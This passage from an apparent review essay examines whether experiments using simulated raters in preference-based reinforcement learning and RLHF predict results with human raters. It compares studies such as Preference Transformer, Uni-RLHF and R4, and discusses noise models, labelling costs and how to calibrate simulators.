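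The learned rewards were still far from the true ones. Baur and colleagues measured the difference on the grids with the EPIC distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale, a constant or shaping. With all four kinds of feedback, the distance on the cliff grid was 0.481, even though agents scored 100. This agrees with the weak link that Metz and colleagues found, and shaping can't fully explain it because EPIC ignores shaping.

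After learning the rewards, Baur and colleagues also changed the environments and trained new agents on the same rewards. As they made more of the actions random on two of the grids, performance fell more slowly with the combined reward than with a reward from one kind of feedback. In Lunar Lander with stronger gravity and wind, the reward from demonstrations alone still worked better than the combined reward.

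### The same total amount of feedback

In these experiments, the combined method also had more data. On the grids it received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and 1 demonstration, while the method that learned only from demonstrations received only the demonstration. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a fixed total of 64 labels, or 256 for Lunar Lander. For each combination, they used an automatic search to divide the total among the kinds of feedback.

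| Task | Best single kind | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with traps | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

On two of the three grids, combining all four kinds of feedback did much worse than using the best single kind. In Acrobot and CartPole, nearly every method scored close to 100, so those results can't show which works better. With equal numbers of labels, only the pairs on the first two grids show a clear benefit from combining feedback. The benefit on the second grid is less certain than on the first, because the other scores on these grids have standard errors of up to about 12 points.

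The poor results for all four kinds may be partly due to the search. It could have given almost all 64 labels to the pair that scored 99.1 on the cliff grid, which should have produced a similar score, but it evidently didn't find a good division in its 125 to 200 attempts. The search also evaluated each attempt by the agent's return on the ground-truth reward, so researchers couldn't repeat it with people, because people's true reward is unknown.

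The test equalises the number of labels, but not the information or the human effort. A whole demonstrated landing and a choice between two 32-step clips each count as one label.

On the grid with traps, the combination of all four had the lowest EPIC distance of the 11 combinations (0.478), which means its reward was the most accurate by this measure. The agent trained on that reward was still one of the weaker ones, with a return of 46.3.

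### Corrupted feedback

The simulated raters in the main experiments fit MAVRL's assumptions closely. According to the appendix on feedback simulation, Baur and colleagues generate each kind of feedback with the same family of formulas that the learner uses to interpret it. There are small differences. For example, the learner has to estimate Q-values, while the generator takes them from a reference solution or, in the published code, from pre-trained expert policies. Even so, the learner achieved its high scores with an essentially correct model of the raters.

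One experiment tested a mismatch between the learner and the simulated raters by making the raters much less reliable without adjusting the learner. The table shows how much of its original score the combined method kept.

| Corrupted feedback | Grid with a cliff | Grid with sparse rewards | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Ratings | 100% | 100% | 105% |
| Stops | 100% | 90% | 105% |
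| Demonstrations | 38% | 50% | 77% |
| All four | 43% | 50% | 56% |

The combined method kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. Learners given only the corrupted kind of feedback usually did far worse. On the grid with sparse rewards, for example, a learner with only corrupted comparisons kept 25% of its score. But corrupted demonstrations reduced the combined method's score to between 38% and 50% on the first two grids.

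The corruption was extreme, with the demonstrator's β dropping to 0.1 while the learner continued to assume 10. If two actions differ in Q-value by 0.5, such a demonstrator picks the better one 51% of the time, but the learner's assumed β implies 99%. The learner therefore treats nearly random behaviour as expert. Ghosal and colleagues show that when a person makes a choice that is worse than the best option by an amount d, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βd), where β is the value the learner assumes. With d = 0.5, this bound is 61% for β = 1 but only 0.7% for β = 10, so a single mistake can almost rule out the true reward. They recommend erring towards a low β if the right value is unknown.

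The comparisons were just as random, with a β of 0.01 where the learner assumed 5. They probably did less damage because there were 64 of them, and random answers tend to cancel out. Each grid had only one demonstration, so there were no others to offset its errors. More demonstrations might make the method less fragile, but Baur and colleagues didn't test this.

All these tests vary how reliable the simulated raters are, but not the kind of rule they follow. None of them includes a rater who compares segments by regret, or one who presses the wrong key as often on easy pairs as on hard ones, though either would break the learner's assumptions.

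## Simulated and human raters compared directly

The most direct way to check a simulated rater is to train one set of agents on its labels and another on human labels, using the same method, and compare the results. Researchers have published such comparisons since at least 2017. Agents trained on human labels often scored about the same as agents trained on simulated labels, or slightly worse. How these results bear on the use of simulated raters depends on what the researchers measured.

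### Agreement, scores and preferences

Researchers often treat three questions as one: whether people and the program give the same labels to the same behaviour, whether agents trained on the two sets of labels earn equally high returns on the built-in reward, and whether people who watch the agents like their behaviour equally well.

Comparing raters' labels can give a different result from comparing the agents trained on them. In the room with the rug, one rater may give stepping on the rug a penalty of 2 and another a penalty of 40. They would score a walk across it very differently, but a robot trained by either rater goes around it. An agent can also fail even when every pair is labeled correctly, like the feeding robot that moved its spoon past the person's mouth.

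Scoring on the built-in reward treats a difference in aims as an error. Suppose a person doesn't mind the rug and wants the robot to dock as soon as possible. That person's labels teach the robot to cross the rug, as intended. On the built-in reward, crossing scores 5 and going round scores 8.1, so the test records a loss of 38%. Careless answers could cause the same loss, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases. A simulated rater that works from the built-in reward never loses points for having different aims.

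### Contractors and an error-free program in 2017

Christiano and colleagues compared simulated and human raters on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They collected 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Contractors made most of these comparisons, though one of the researchers judged the clips of two of the robots. The simulated rater always preferred the clip with the higher reward.

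On most of the robot tasks, a human comparison was between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. In most of the games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often matched about 3,300 simulated labels, 40% fewer than the number of human labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels did worse because contractors made mistakes, were inconsistent with one another on the same run, and worked at an uneven pace that concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. The uneven pace is unrelated to the contractors' judgement, since it arises because people work in shifts, while a program answers each query as soon as it arrives.

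In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels did better than agents trained on simulated labels or directly on the game's score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it earns little reward to learn from. People favoured any progress towards passing a car, even when the game didn't reward it, so their labels gave the agent more guidance. Human labels also worked better with Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the raters were told to put standing upright first. But in Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are hard to follow.

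The set-up probably made the human raters' answers more like the program's. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large forces from the robots' rewards because raters can't see forces. They also told contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clips. These instructions come close to describing the reward rule, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later showed that asking about immediate outcomes moves people's answers towards that rule.

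Each human result also comes from a single training run, while the simulated results average five runs for the robots and three for the games. Random variation between training runs could therefore explain the smaller differences.

In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the hopping robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons they made themselves. They had no built-in reward for backflips, and even a perfect series of them would probably score badly on the usual reward for moving forwards.

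### The same clips judged by people and a program

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used recorded behaviour so that people and a program could judge the same pairs of clips. The twelve sets of recordings showed an ant-like robot finding its way through mazes, hopping and walking robots, and a robot arm lifting a cube or moving a can. The researchers acted as the human raters and made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per set. The program always chose the clip with the higher total reward.

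They trained three kinds of reward model on each set of labels. The simplest scores every step on its own, and another also takes earlier steps into account. The new model, a transformer, also learns how much weight to give each step of a clip. The table gives average scores over eight runs. Scores for the arm are success rates in per cent, and on the other tasks 100 means expert level.

| Tasks | Rater | Single steps | With memory | Transformer |
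|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Program | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Mazes | People | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking | Program | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Hopping and walking | People | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Program | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm | People | 73 | 69 | 75 |

When people supplied the labels instead of the program, the averages fell by up to 17 points for the two older kinds of model and by at most 3 for the transformer. Tests with the program alone would have made the older models look better than they are with people.

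In hopping and walking, the models' ranking also changes. The model with memory ranks first when the program supplies the labels, and the transformer ranks first when people do. This reversal depends on one set of hopping recordings, where the standard deviation between runs was 24 to 38 points. Without that set, the transformer ranks first with both kinds of labels.

Kim and colleagues also measured how often the labels agreed and found frequent disagreement in all tasks. In one example, the program picked an ant that was closer to the goal but lying on its back. They concluded that tests with scripted raters can mislead and called for a new benchmark. Knox and colleagues had seen similar disagreement in their delivery game.

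However, the disagreement rate isn't an error rate for either side. Human raters were told to mark down an ant that had fallen or was heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal, and a hopping robot that landed unsteadily, even if it had travelled further. The built-in rewards have no such rules, so people who followed their instructions perfectly would still have disagreed with the program.

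### A hundred crowd workers

The researchers who labelled those clips knew robotics well. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) instead hired about 100 workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. Each worker saw five examples with an expert's explanation, and the researchers discarded labels that fell below a set accuracy on clips the experts had already judged. In a trial on one driving task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. That figure measures agreement between people who had the same goal in mind, and a worker can reach it while disagreeing with the built-in reward.

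Yuan and colleagues then trained agents on 24 sets of recordings, with three reinforcement learning algorithms and two kinds of reward model. Each cell in the table gives two average scores, the first with the program's labels and the second with the crowd's.

| Algorithm and reward model | Running, hopping and walking | Mazes | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, single steps | 74 / 73 | 59 / 56 | 53 / 49 |
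| IQL, transformer | 70 / 69 | 58 / 56 | 55 / 54 |
| CQL, single steps | 51 / 50 | 29 / 37 | 42 / 40 |
| CQL, transformer | 52 / 56 | 46 / 50 | 42 / 42 |
| TD3BC, single steps | 75 / 52 | 28 / 24 | 3 / 2 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63 / 72 | 22 / 25 | 5 / 6 |

The program's labels gave better results in 11 of the 18 comparisons before rounding. With IQL, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues also used, scores from the two kinds of labels never differed by more than about 4 points. With TD3BC, crowd labels lowered the average score for the running, hopping and walking robots by 23 points with one reward model and raised it by 8 points with the other. The effect of replacing people with a program therefore depends on the rest of the method, though each average comes from only three runs.

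The workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each of five Atari games. Agents trained on the workers' labels scored higher than agents trained on the program's labels in all five, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. The clearest gain was in Breakout, where agents scored 33.5 points with the workers' labels and 3.0 with the program's.

In Qbert, the agent scored about 11,300 points with the crowd's labels and about 8,200 with the program's, although human labels had failed in this game in 2017. Two differences from the 2017 set-up may have helped. Workers were told to practise for at least ten minutes, twice as long as the 2017 contractors, and the agent learned from recordings of play that was already fairly good. The instructions also told workers that the clip with more points was the better one, so their criterion could differ little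 from the program's.

In three driving tasks, Yuan and colleagues measured how often the car reached its destination instead of how much reward it earned. The car succeeded in 71% of attempts on average with crowd labels and 63% with the program's labels. Most of the gain came from a left turn at a junction, where success rose from 52% to 70%.

The choice of measure may have favoured the crowd. The workers were told to put arriving and avoiding collisions first, and the crowd's agents were tested on that goal. The program's labels also reflected minor terms in the eight-part built-in reward, such as small bonuses for staying in the correct lane and penalties for changing lanes. Scores on the full reward might have favoured the crowd less. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that predefined rewards remain a weakness of their evaluation, since real applications may not have them.

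### Eight people with their own rating scales

The studies up to 2024 compared people and programs on choices between two clips. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, compared them on ratings. Their method, R4, uses only the order of the ratings. Of the eight people who took part, seven rated a robot arm reaching for a target (Reacher) and six rated the hopping robot. The researchers used 100 ratings per person and task, and trained separate reward models for each person.

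Participants chose their own scales of 4 to 12 grades. They often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar returns, whereas the simulated rater assigns grades strictly by return. Still, on Reacher, agents trained on human ratings performed only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings. Kharyal and colleagues take this as evidence that R4 is robust to variation in human ratings.

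Some of that variability may come from the instructions for Reacher, which recommended slow, controlled movement and ranked staying at the target above touching it several times. Two clips with similar returns could therefore deserve different ratings. The simulated experiments also had the same number of clips in every grade, while some human participants used a grade only once. The small gap in performance reflects the combined effect of all these differences.

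For research on learning methods, it matters more whether human and simulated ratings put the methods in the same order. With human ratings, R4 scored −28 on Reacher, compared with −45 for an older rating method, RbRL. With the hopping robot, R4 scored 1,410 and RbRL 724. R4 also scored higher than RbRL on Reacher with simulated ratings. The simulated tests with fixed recordings didn't include the hopping robot, so the order can be compared on only one task.

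Seven of the eight participants worked or studied in computing, and three of those specialised in reinforcement learning. Because each reward model learned from one person, the study does not show what happens when people with different standards label the same dataset. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

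### Ten labels per task

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents VOTP, a method that starts from ten labelled pairs of clips and infers labels for 10,000 or 50,000 more. It matches the unlabelled clips to the labelled ones using a network trained on videos of everyday activities. Four people without a background in robotics labelled the robot-arm tasks. For the hopping and walking robots, the researchers reused human labels from Kim and colleagues.

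The table gives average scores over five runs. The last column comes from another experiment in the same paper, in which the agent learned from the recordings with every reward set to zero. In "half expert", half the recordings show an expert and half show a partly trained agent. In "replay", the recordings show a partly trained agent's practice.

| Recordings | Program's labels | People's labels | All rewards zero |
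|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, half expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walking, replay | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walking, half expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The plate and puck tasks probably do have the same average score, since the paper's main results also give 57.6 for both. The match could plausibly be a coincidence, because each average comes from 125 test episodes and 72 successes make exactly 57.6%. The paper's comparison also gives both tasks a standard deviation of 5.4, but the main results give 7.4 for the puck, so the puck's 5.4 is probably a copying error.

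The whole gap between the averages comes from the walking robot. On the other five tasks, scores averaged 75.6 with people's labels and 75.2 with the program's. The drop from 108.1 to 90.8 is far too large to come from chance in training, but it may reflect which ten labels the researchers used. With 100 human labels for the same recordings, Kim and colleagues had reached 110.1, compared with 110.0 with the program's labels.

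A batch of ten labels can easily be unrepresentative. If a person agrees with the built-in reward on 80% of pairs, about one batch in nine will contain no disagreements, and about one in eight will contain four or more. Repeating the training with new random seeds doesn't fix this if every run uses the same ten labels.

### One set of recordings in three studies

The VOTP comparison leaves out the replay recordings of the hopping robot. The researchers used human labels for these recordings in their main experiments because even large numbers of scripted labels were ineffective with the methods they tested. Two earlier studies got usable results from scripted labels with the same recordings and the same algorithm, IQL.

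| Study | Reward model | Program's labels | People's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Single steps | 63 | 12 |
| Kim and colleagues | Transformer | 94 | 85 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single steps | 70 | 87 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Transformer | 64 | 23 |

Replacing the program with human raters changed the score by between −51 and +17 points. With human labels, the transformer led by 73 points in one study and trailed by 64 in the other. The studies used different raters and different versions of the reward models, so nobody can attribute these differences to human judgement alone. A single comparison on such a task is weak evidence about human raters in general.

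### Easy tasks and small groups

Equal scores are evidence about the quality of the labels only if worse labels would have lowered the scores. In the half-expert walking recordings, an agent trained with no reward scored 100.7 because the recordings contain so much good walking to copy. Kim and colleagues' two sets of labels both led to scores of about 110 on this task, so the result hardly tests the labels.

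The puck-sweeping task also had a narrow range of success rates, from 46.6% with no reward to 65.6% with the true reward. Success rates with human labels and with the program's labels differed by 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 6. Human labels could have lowered the success rate by half of that 19-point range without the experiment reliably detecting it.

Small groups can miss some types of rater. If one person in ten rates in a way that breaks a learning method, a group of eight has a 43% chance of including none of them. The studies with larger or more varied groups don't rule this out, because the crowd workers in Uni-RLHF had to agree with experts before their labels counted. That filter was sensible for building a good dataset, but it removed some of the human variation that simulated raters also lack.

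At least four of the five studies also gave people detailed instructions about what counts as good behaviour. These studies therefore do not show how well a program can stand in for people who have to decide for themselves what they want from a robot.

### Which agent people prefer

None of the five studies asked people to choose, in a blind test, between an agent trained on human feedback and one trained on simulated feedback. Kim and colleagues came closest. The researchers were again the judges. They compared anonymous clips of maze agents, skipping pairs in which both failed equally, and preferred the agents trained with the transformer, but all the agents had learned from human labels. Yuan and colleagues asked five people to pick the most human-like of three walking clips. All five chose the one the researchers had intended, but none of the clips showed an agent trained on simulated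 feedback.

A blind choice between the two agents would help explain a gap in their scores. In the room with the rug, the person in a hurry would choose the robot that crosses the rug despite its lower return, and that choice would reveal a difference in aims. If the same person chose the robot that goes around the rug, the gap would more likely come from mistakes in the labels or a failure to learn from them.

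## Whether results on simulated raters hold for people

Experiments with simulated raters usually support an inference of this form: method X beats method Y with simulated raters, so X will also beat Y with people. The inference concerns only the order of the methods, and both may score lower with people. It has four premises:

1. People judge behaviour by something like a fixed reward.
2. The simulated rater's errors resemble people's errors in the ways that matter to X and Y.
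3. Each kind of feedback costs people what the experiment assumes.
4. Any remaining mismatch affects X and Y alike.

### Do people judge by a fixed reward?

Most simulated raters add up rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, argued that people may not judge this way, because someone watching a clip still remembers its beginning when judging its end. They may care about the order of events, or an early mistake may put them in a bad mood. People who rate an experience afterwards also tend to give extra weight to its high and low points and to its end, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. Early and colleagues therefore let the reward depend on a hidden state h that changes as the clip goes on:

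G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Here G is the person's overall judgement and δ is the rule that updates h. Suppose a person subtracts 4 points the first time the robot steps on the rug and 8 points the second time. A reward model that looks only at the current step must give both steps the same penalty. A penalty of 6 gives the right total for a walk with two rug steps but is too harsh for a walk with one. In one of the researchers' tests, each item moved a hidden dial up or down, and the dial's position determined the item's value. A model without memory predicted the totals with a mean squared error of 5.49, compared with 0.11 for a model with memory.

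One reply is that a simulated rater can have a memory too. Once the state includes h, the reward is again a fixed function of the state, and Early and colleagues tested their own method with simulated raters. This works if the experimenter knows what people remember and how that affects their ratings. Otherwise the experiment may favour a simpler reward model that would do worse with people.

People may also have a fixed reward that differs from the benchmark's. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's return displayed above it. The paper reports that in some comparisons most of them preferred the clip with the lower return, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. A steady dislike of clumsiness is compatible with the first premise, but a test on the benchmark's reward would count it as an error, as it would for the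 person in a hurry to see the robot dock.

### Which errors matter?

Metz and colleagues expect experiments to become more realistic once researchers fit the error model to measurements of people. Early and colleagues list three differences between their simulated labels and human ones: people find exact totals harder to give than comparisons, can label only a small part of the data, and make errors. They tested only the effect of errors. Performance declined gradually as errors increased, which gave them some confidence that the method would work with people. However, their simulated rater gave a numerical total for every episode, so the test provides little evidence about learning from a few comparisons.

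Leaving errors out can also distort a comparison. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) says that most research on learning from preferences in robotics uses an oracle to save money, and warns that the oracle's lack of noise can be harmful. As the gamble example showed, an error-free rater reveals which option is better but not by how much. A method that relies on the size of differences might therefore do better with people than the simulation suggests.

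A defender of simulation can reply that the simulated rater only has to reproduce the human errors to which X and Y respond differently. These errors are hard to identify in advance. They are most numerous for methods that try to detect wrong labels, because the whole advantage of such methods depends on how errors are distributed. Li and colleagues tested one of these methods with several error patterns but left the question of how often non-experts produce them to future studies. Until someone measures this, an experimenter can at least test whether X outperforms Y under every pattern that seems plausible.

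### What does feedback cost people?

If two methods need the same number of labels of the same kind, the cost of a label can't change how they rank. Cost matters when an experiment compares equal numbers of different kinds of labels. Metz and colleagues made such a comparison, although they acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

If a comparison takes a person 4 seconds and a description takes 40, that person can supply 10,000 comparisons or 1,000 descriptions in about 11 hours. A simulated experiment with 10,000 of each doesn't show which is the better use of that time. The experimenter can repeat the simulation with different numbers of labels and report the ratio of labeling times at which one type of feedback overtakes the other. Readers can then apply their own estimate of the ratio, but someone still has to time people to find out which estimate is right.

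Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, did this kind of accounting in dollars. Their results show how much a comparison can depend on the budget, though they studied AI feedback as a replacement for human feedback, not simulated raters as research tools. They trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on preferences between replies. In the human datasets, people chose between the replies. In the synthetic ones, one language model wrote the conversations and another chose between the replies. The researchers estimated that a human example cost $1.30, and a synthetic one about 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. For helpfulness, $100 therefore buys 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic ones.

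Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that it levelled off because of the data's quality, since all of it came from one small generator and one judge. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, when the best human source overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models. On summaries, human data didn't catch up at any budget they tested. Splitting $13,000 between the two kinds of data didn't combine their strengths. For summaries with Llama-3.1-8B, mixtures won 52 to 56% of comparisons against reference summaries, while human data alone won 59% and synthetic data alone won 72%.

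The human datasets also differed. One contained preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and models trained on it did worse than untrained models. Human labels are therefore not always a good standard for judging a simulated rater.

A language model also judged the results, and it could have favoured synthetic data if its preferences were similar to those of the model that labelled that data. Two of the researchers checked 50 of its decisions per task. On summaries, they agreed with the judge 78% and 66% of the time, and with each other 60% of the time. The judge agreed with each researcher about as often as they agreed with each other, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate bias towards synthetic data.

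### When a mismatch changes the order

An invented example shows why it matters whether a mismatch affects both methods alike. A segment has a true score of 60 out of 100, and the learner receives 25 ratings of it. Method X estimates the score by taking the average of the ratings, and method Y by taking their median. The simulated rater makes Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each method's estimate.

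| Raters | X (average) | Y (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rater | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| People whose Gaussian errors are twice as large | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| People with the simulated rater's errors who also enter 0 by mistake 10% of the time | 7.2 | 3.1 |

Larger errors of the same kind make both methods worse but leave X ahead. Occasional ratings of zero put the median ahead, because they lower the average by 6 points and the median by little more than 1. X did best in the simulation because it averages ratings, which is the ideal method for the Gaussian errors the simulator produces. Training a reward model on ratings with a squared-error loss also in effect assumes Gaussian errors, since this loss pulls the model's predictions towards the average rating.

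Experiments often give a method an advantage by testing it on labels generated by the same rule it assumes. Knox and colleagues did this for each learner in their grid-world tests. Those results couldn't show which learner to use without their later test with people. A fairer simulation would also give each learner labels generated by the other's rule.

Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, argue that a simulation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. They cite research on search engines, in which systems are scored against incomplete lists of relevant documents. The gaps usually have little effect on how the systems compare. This supports the fourth premise in cases where a flaw is unrelated to the differences between the methods, as with the larger Gaussian errors in the table.

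Studies of language models have tested rankings more directly. Their simulated raters are language models playing users, so the results apply to robot tasks only by analogy. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated and human rankings of models in 1,855 trials with 497 people. The models' overall strengths, estimated from each set of rankings, correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the set-up. However, the simulation matched individual people less closely than they agreed with themselves. Its errors about individuals apparently cancelled out in the average. Such a simulator may be good enough to find the most popular model but not to compare methods that adapt to each user.

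*EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle users' emotions, found a looser match. Its two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, but at only 0.82 and 0.70 with the human ranking. Most of the gap came from a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 ranked several places lower with people, who seemed to care more than the simulators did about how a model positions itself in a conversation. Claude more often spoke as an outside helper, and Kimi sometimes included its inner monologue in a reply. Even when the overall correlation is high, simulators can therefore be badly wrong about the two methods a researcher wants to compare.

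*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) argues that the use of simulated users rests on untested assumptions about how closely they resemble people. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that the study compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks and found many simulators too polite and forgiving. A forgiving simulator probably helps a system that makes many mistakes more than one that makes few. Unlike an equal increase in every system's score, this would narrow or hide the gap between them.

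### One reward in three roles

In the main experiments by Metz and colleagues, the same reward trains the experts, produces the labels and grades the final agents. Anything the reward leaves out is therefore missing from all three steps. If the reward for a walking robot ignores noise, the experts may learn to stamp. Their demonstrations then include stamping, the ratings don't penalise it, and an agent that stamps can still get the highest score.

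Simulated raters are usually defended as a fair test of a narrower question, whether an algorithm can recover a known target from limited or distorted answers. Statisticians test their methods in the same way, on data generated from values they chose themselves. The test isn't trivial, since even with error-free labels many agents fell well short of the experts on Swimmer and Ant. A method that can't recover a reward from flawless answers is unlikely to do well with people, unless people give more helpful answers than the program, as they did in Enduro.

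The defence is valid but limited. An experiment with a simulated rater can show that a method recovers the target reward, but it can't show whether people want that target, whether they could answer the method's questions, or whether their answers would contain information that the reward lacks. Such experiments are also biased against some useful methods. An interface that helps people work out what they want would show no benefit, because the simulated rater's aims are fixed from the start.

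### Raters fitted to human data

A simulated rater can also learn from people's choices instead of following a hand-written reward. Asghari and colleagues used such a rater and expected their results to hold for people because the rater's choices, like people's, may be too complex for the trained models to represent.

This reasoning addresses a weakness of simulated tests. If the learner and the rater have the same form, the learner can in principle copy the rater exactly, which it could never do with a person. But a large model can be complex in ways that people aren't, so complexity alone doesn't make a rater human. The rater also satisfies the first premise by design, because it gives each reply to a prompt one fixed reward. All four algorithms compared assume the Bradley–Terry formula that the rater uses, so this assumption gives none of them an obvious advantage.

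How the algorithms choose pairs of replies for raters to compare could matter more. For each prompt, the most successful algorithm generates 16 replies and selects the pair for which the predictions of 100 versions of its reward model differ most, while the others select random pairs. If people judge the pairs selected by the most successful algorithm less reliably than the simulator does, that algorithm would lose more of its advantage than the others.

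Fitting the simulator to human data doesn't remove the circularity either, because the same simulator also graded the results. A model's score was the average probability that the simulator would prefer its reply to the original model's on 1,000 prompts kept out of training. Testing on new prompts shows whether a model has learned something general about the simulator's preferences, but not whether people share them. If the simulator overvalued confident replies, the most efficient algorithm would learn that preference fastest and score highest. The researchers measured the more than tenfold reduction in choices with this simulator. They extrapolated the thousandfold reduction they project for a million choices, since they tested only up to 200,000.

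Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, measured how often their simulated users agreed with people. Their system helps non-experts plan a website by asking simple questions, such as which of several features matters most. The simulated user is a language model that can see a description of the intended website. On a test set of 272 samples, human annotators agreed with each other at a rate of 0.722. The researchers then scored the simulators against the answers on which people agreed. DeepSeek R1's agreement was 0.677, and that of a model they had fine-tuned for the task was 0.707.

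These figures are almost equal but measure different things. If the simulators' scores cover only the samples on which people agreed, about 196 of the 272, then the simulators gave a different answer on about 30% of these presumably clearer cases. A fair human benchmark would be another person's answers on the same 196 samples, which would probably match more than 72% of the time. The two simulators differ by about 6 answers, which could easily be chance.

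Overall agreement can also hide errors in the answers that matter most. Zhou and colleagues trained their question-asking model partly with a reward that falls whenever the user answers "don't care". They chose DeepSeek R1 to simulate users because Claude and GPT-5 failed to answer "don't care" or "don't know" when playing non-experts. A simulator that matched people on most questions but gave "don't care" at the wrong times would distort this reward.

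With simulated users and GPT-5, the system's plans met 67% of the requirements, compared with 50% for ordinary conversation. One real user, a non-expert, worked through ten cases, and the plans improved as the person answered more questions. This supports the claim that the system can work with a person. But that person used only the new system, so the test doesn't show whether it would also outperform ordinary conversation for real users.

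### Measuring people before simulating them

To validate a simulated rater, researchers would first have to measure how people's feedback varies. In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz and colleagues listed six influences on the quality of human feedback. They thought studies could isolate the effects of three of them directly, but the effects of the other three only partly.

| Influence | How feedback might vary |
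|---|---|
| Kind of feedback | Comparisons may be more reliable than ratings |
| Task | Complex tasks, or tasks with many good solutions, may be harder to judge |
| Stage of training | People may judge a beginner differently from a skilled agent |
| Personality | Some people are more direct or more easily frustrated |
| Knowledge | Some tasks require expertise |
| Mental demand | Tiring feedback may be incomplete or inaccurate |

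They proposed combining these influences into one rationality coefficient:

β = α_type·β_type + α_task·β_task + α_progress·β_progress + …

Each β on the right describes one influence, and each α is a weight. Researchers can estimate β in one setting by explaining a reward to people and asking them to judge by it. If people pick the segment with the higher return 73% of the time when the two returns differ by 1, β is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

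Estimating β separately for every setting would take far more data. Five kinds of feedback, ten tasks, three stages of training and twenty people make 3,000 combinations. Collecting 100 answers for each, at four seconds per answer, would take more than 300 hours, and demonstrations take longer. The additive formula needs only 38 values of β, one for each kind, task, stage and person. But it assumes that each influence has the same effect whatever the others are. If tiredness makes demonstrations worse but hardly affects comparisons, the formula can't represent the difference. No value of β can account for accidental key presses either.

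People also change during an experiment, so Metz and colleagues suggested repeating the calibration or mixing calibration questions into the training. Some of these questions could repeat earlier ones, which would allow errors to be estimated without knowing the reward. If a person contradicts themselves on 20% of repeated pairs and their errors are independent, each answer has an error rate of about 11%. This method misses systematic errors, since someone who makes the same mistake twice looks consistent.

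Researchers should then put the measurements into the simulator, separately for each person where possible. Balog and Zhai stress that simulated users should vary naturally and include occasional outliers instead of copying an average user. Researchers can check the fit on people whose answers they didn't use for fitting, then repeat the comparison of X and Y across the full range of plausible error rates.

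The measurements may have to be very precise. In the rating example, the median does better than the average once accidental zeros make up a little more than 1% of the ratings. Even if people made no such mistake in 300 ratings, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. If X does better at every plausible rate, a rough measurement is enough.

A simulator can still differ from people in ways nobody thought to measure. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested four existing sets of checks on a simulator that deliberately gave one agent more favourable feedback. None of the four detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Researchers therefore also need to train agents with X and Y on feedback from people and see whether X and Y still rank in the same order.

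Such a test is most useful for methods that make different assumptions about the rater, because their ranking is most likely to reverse. It should also use several separate groups of people. If methods X and Y were equally good, X would win in all five of five groups only about 3% of the time.
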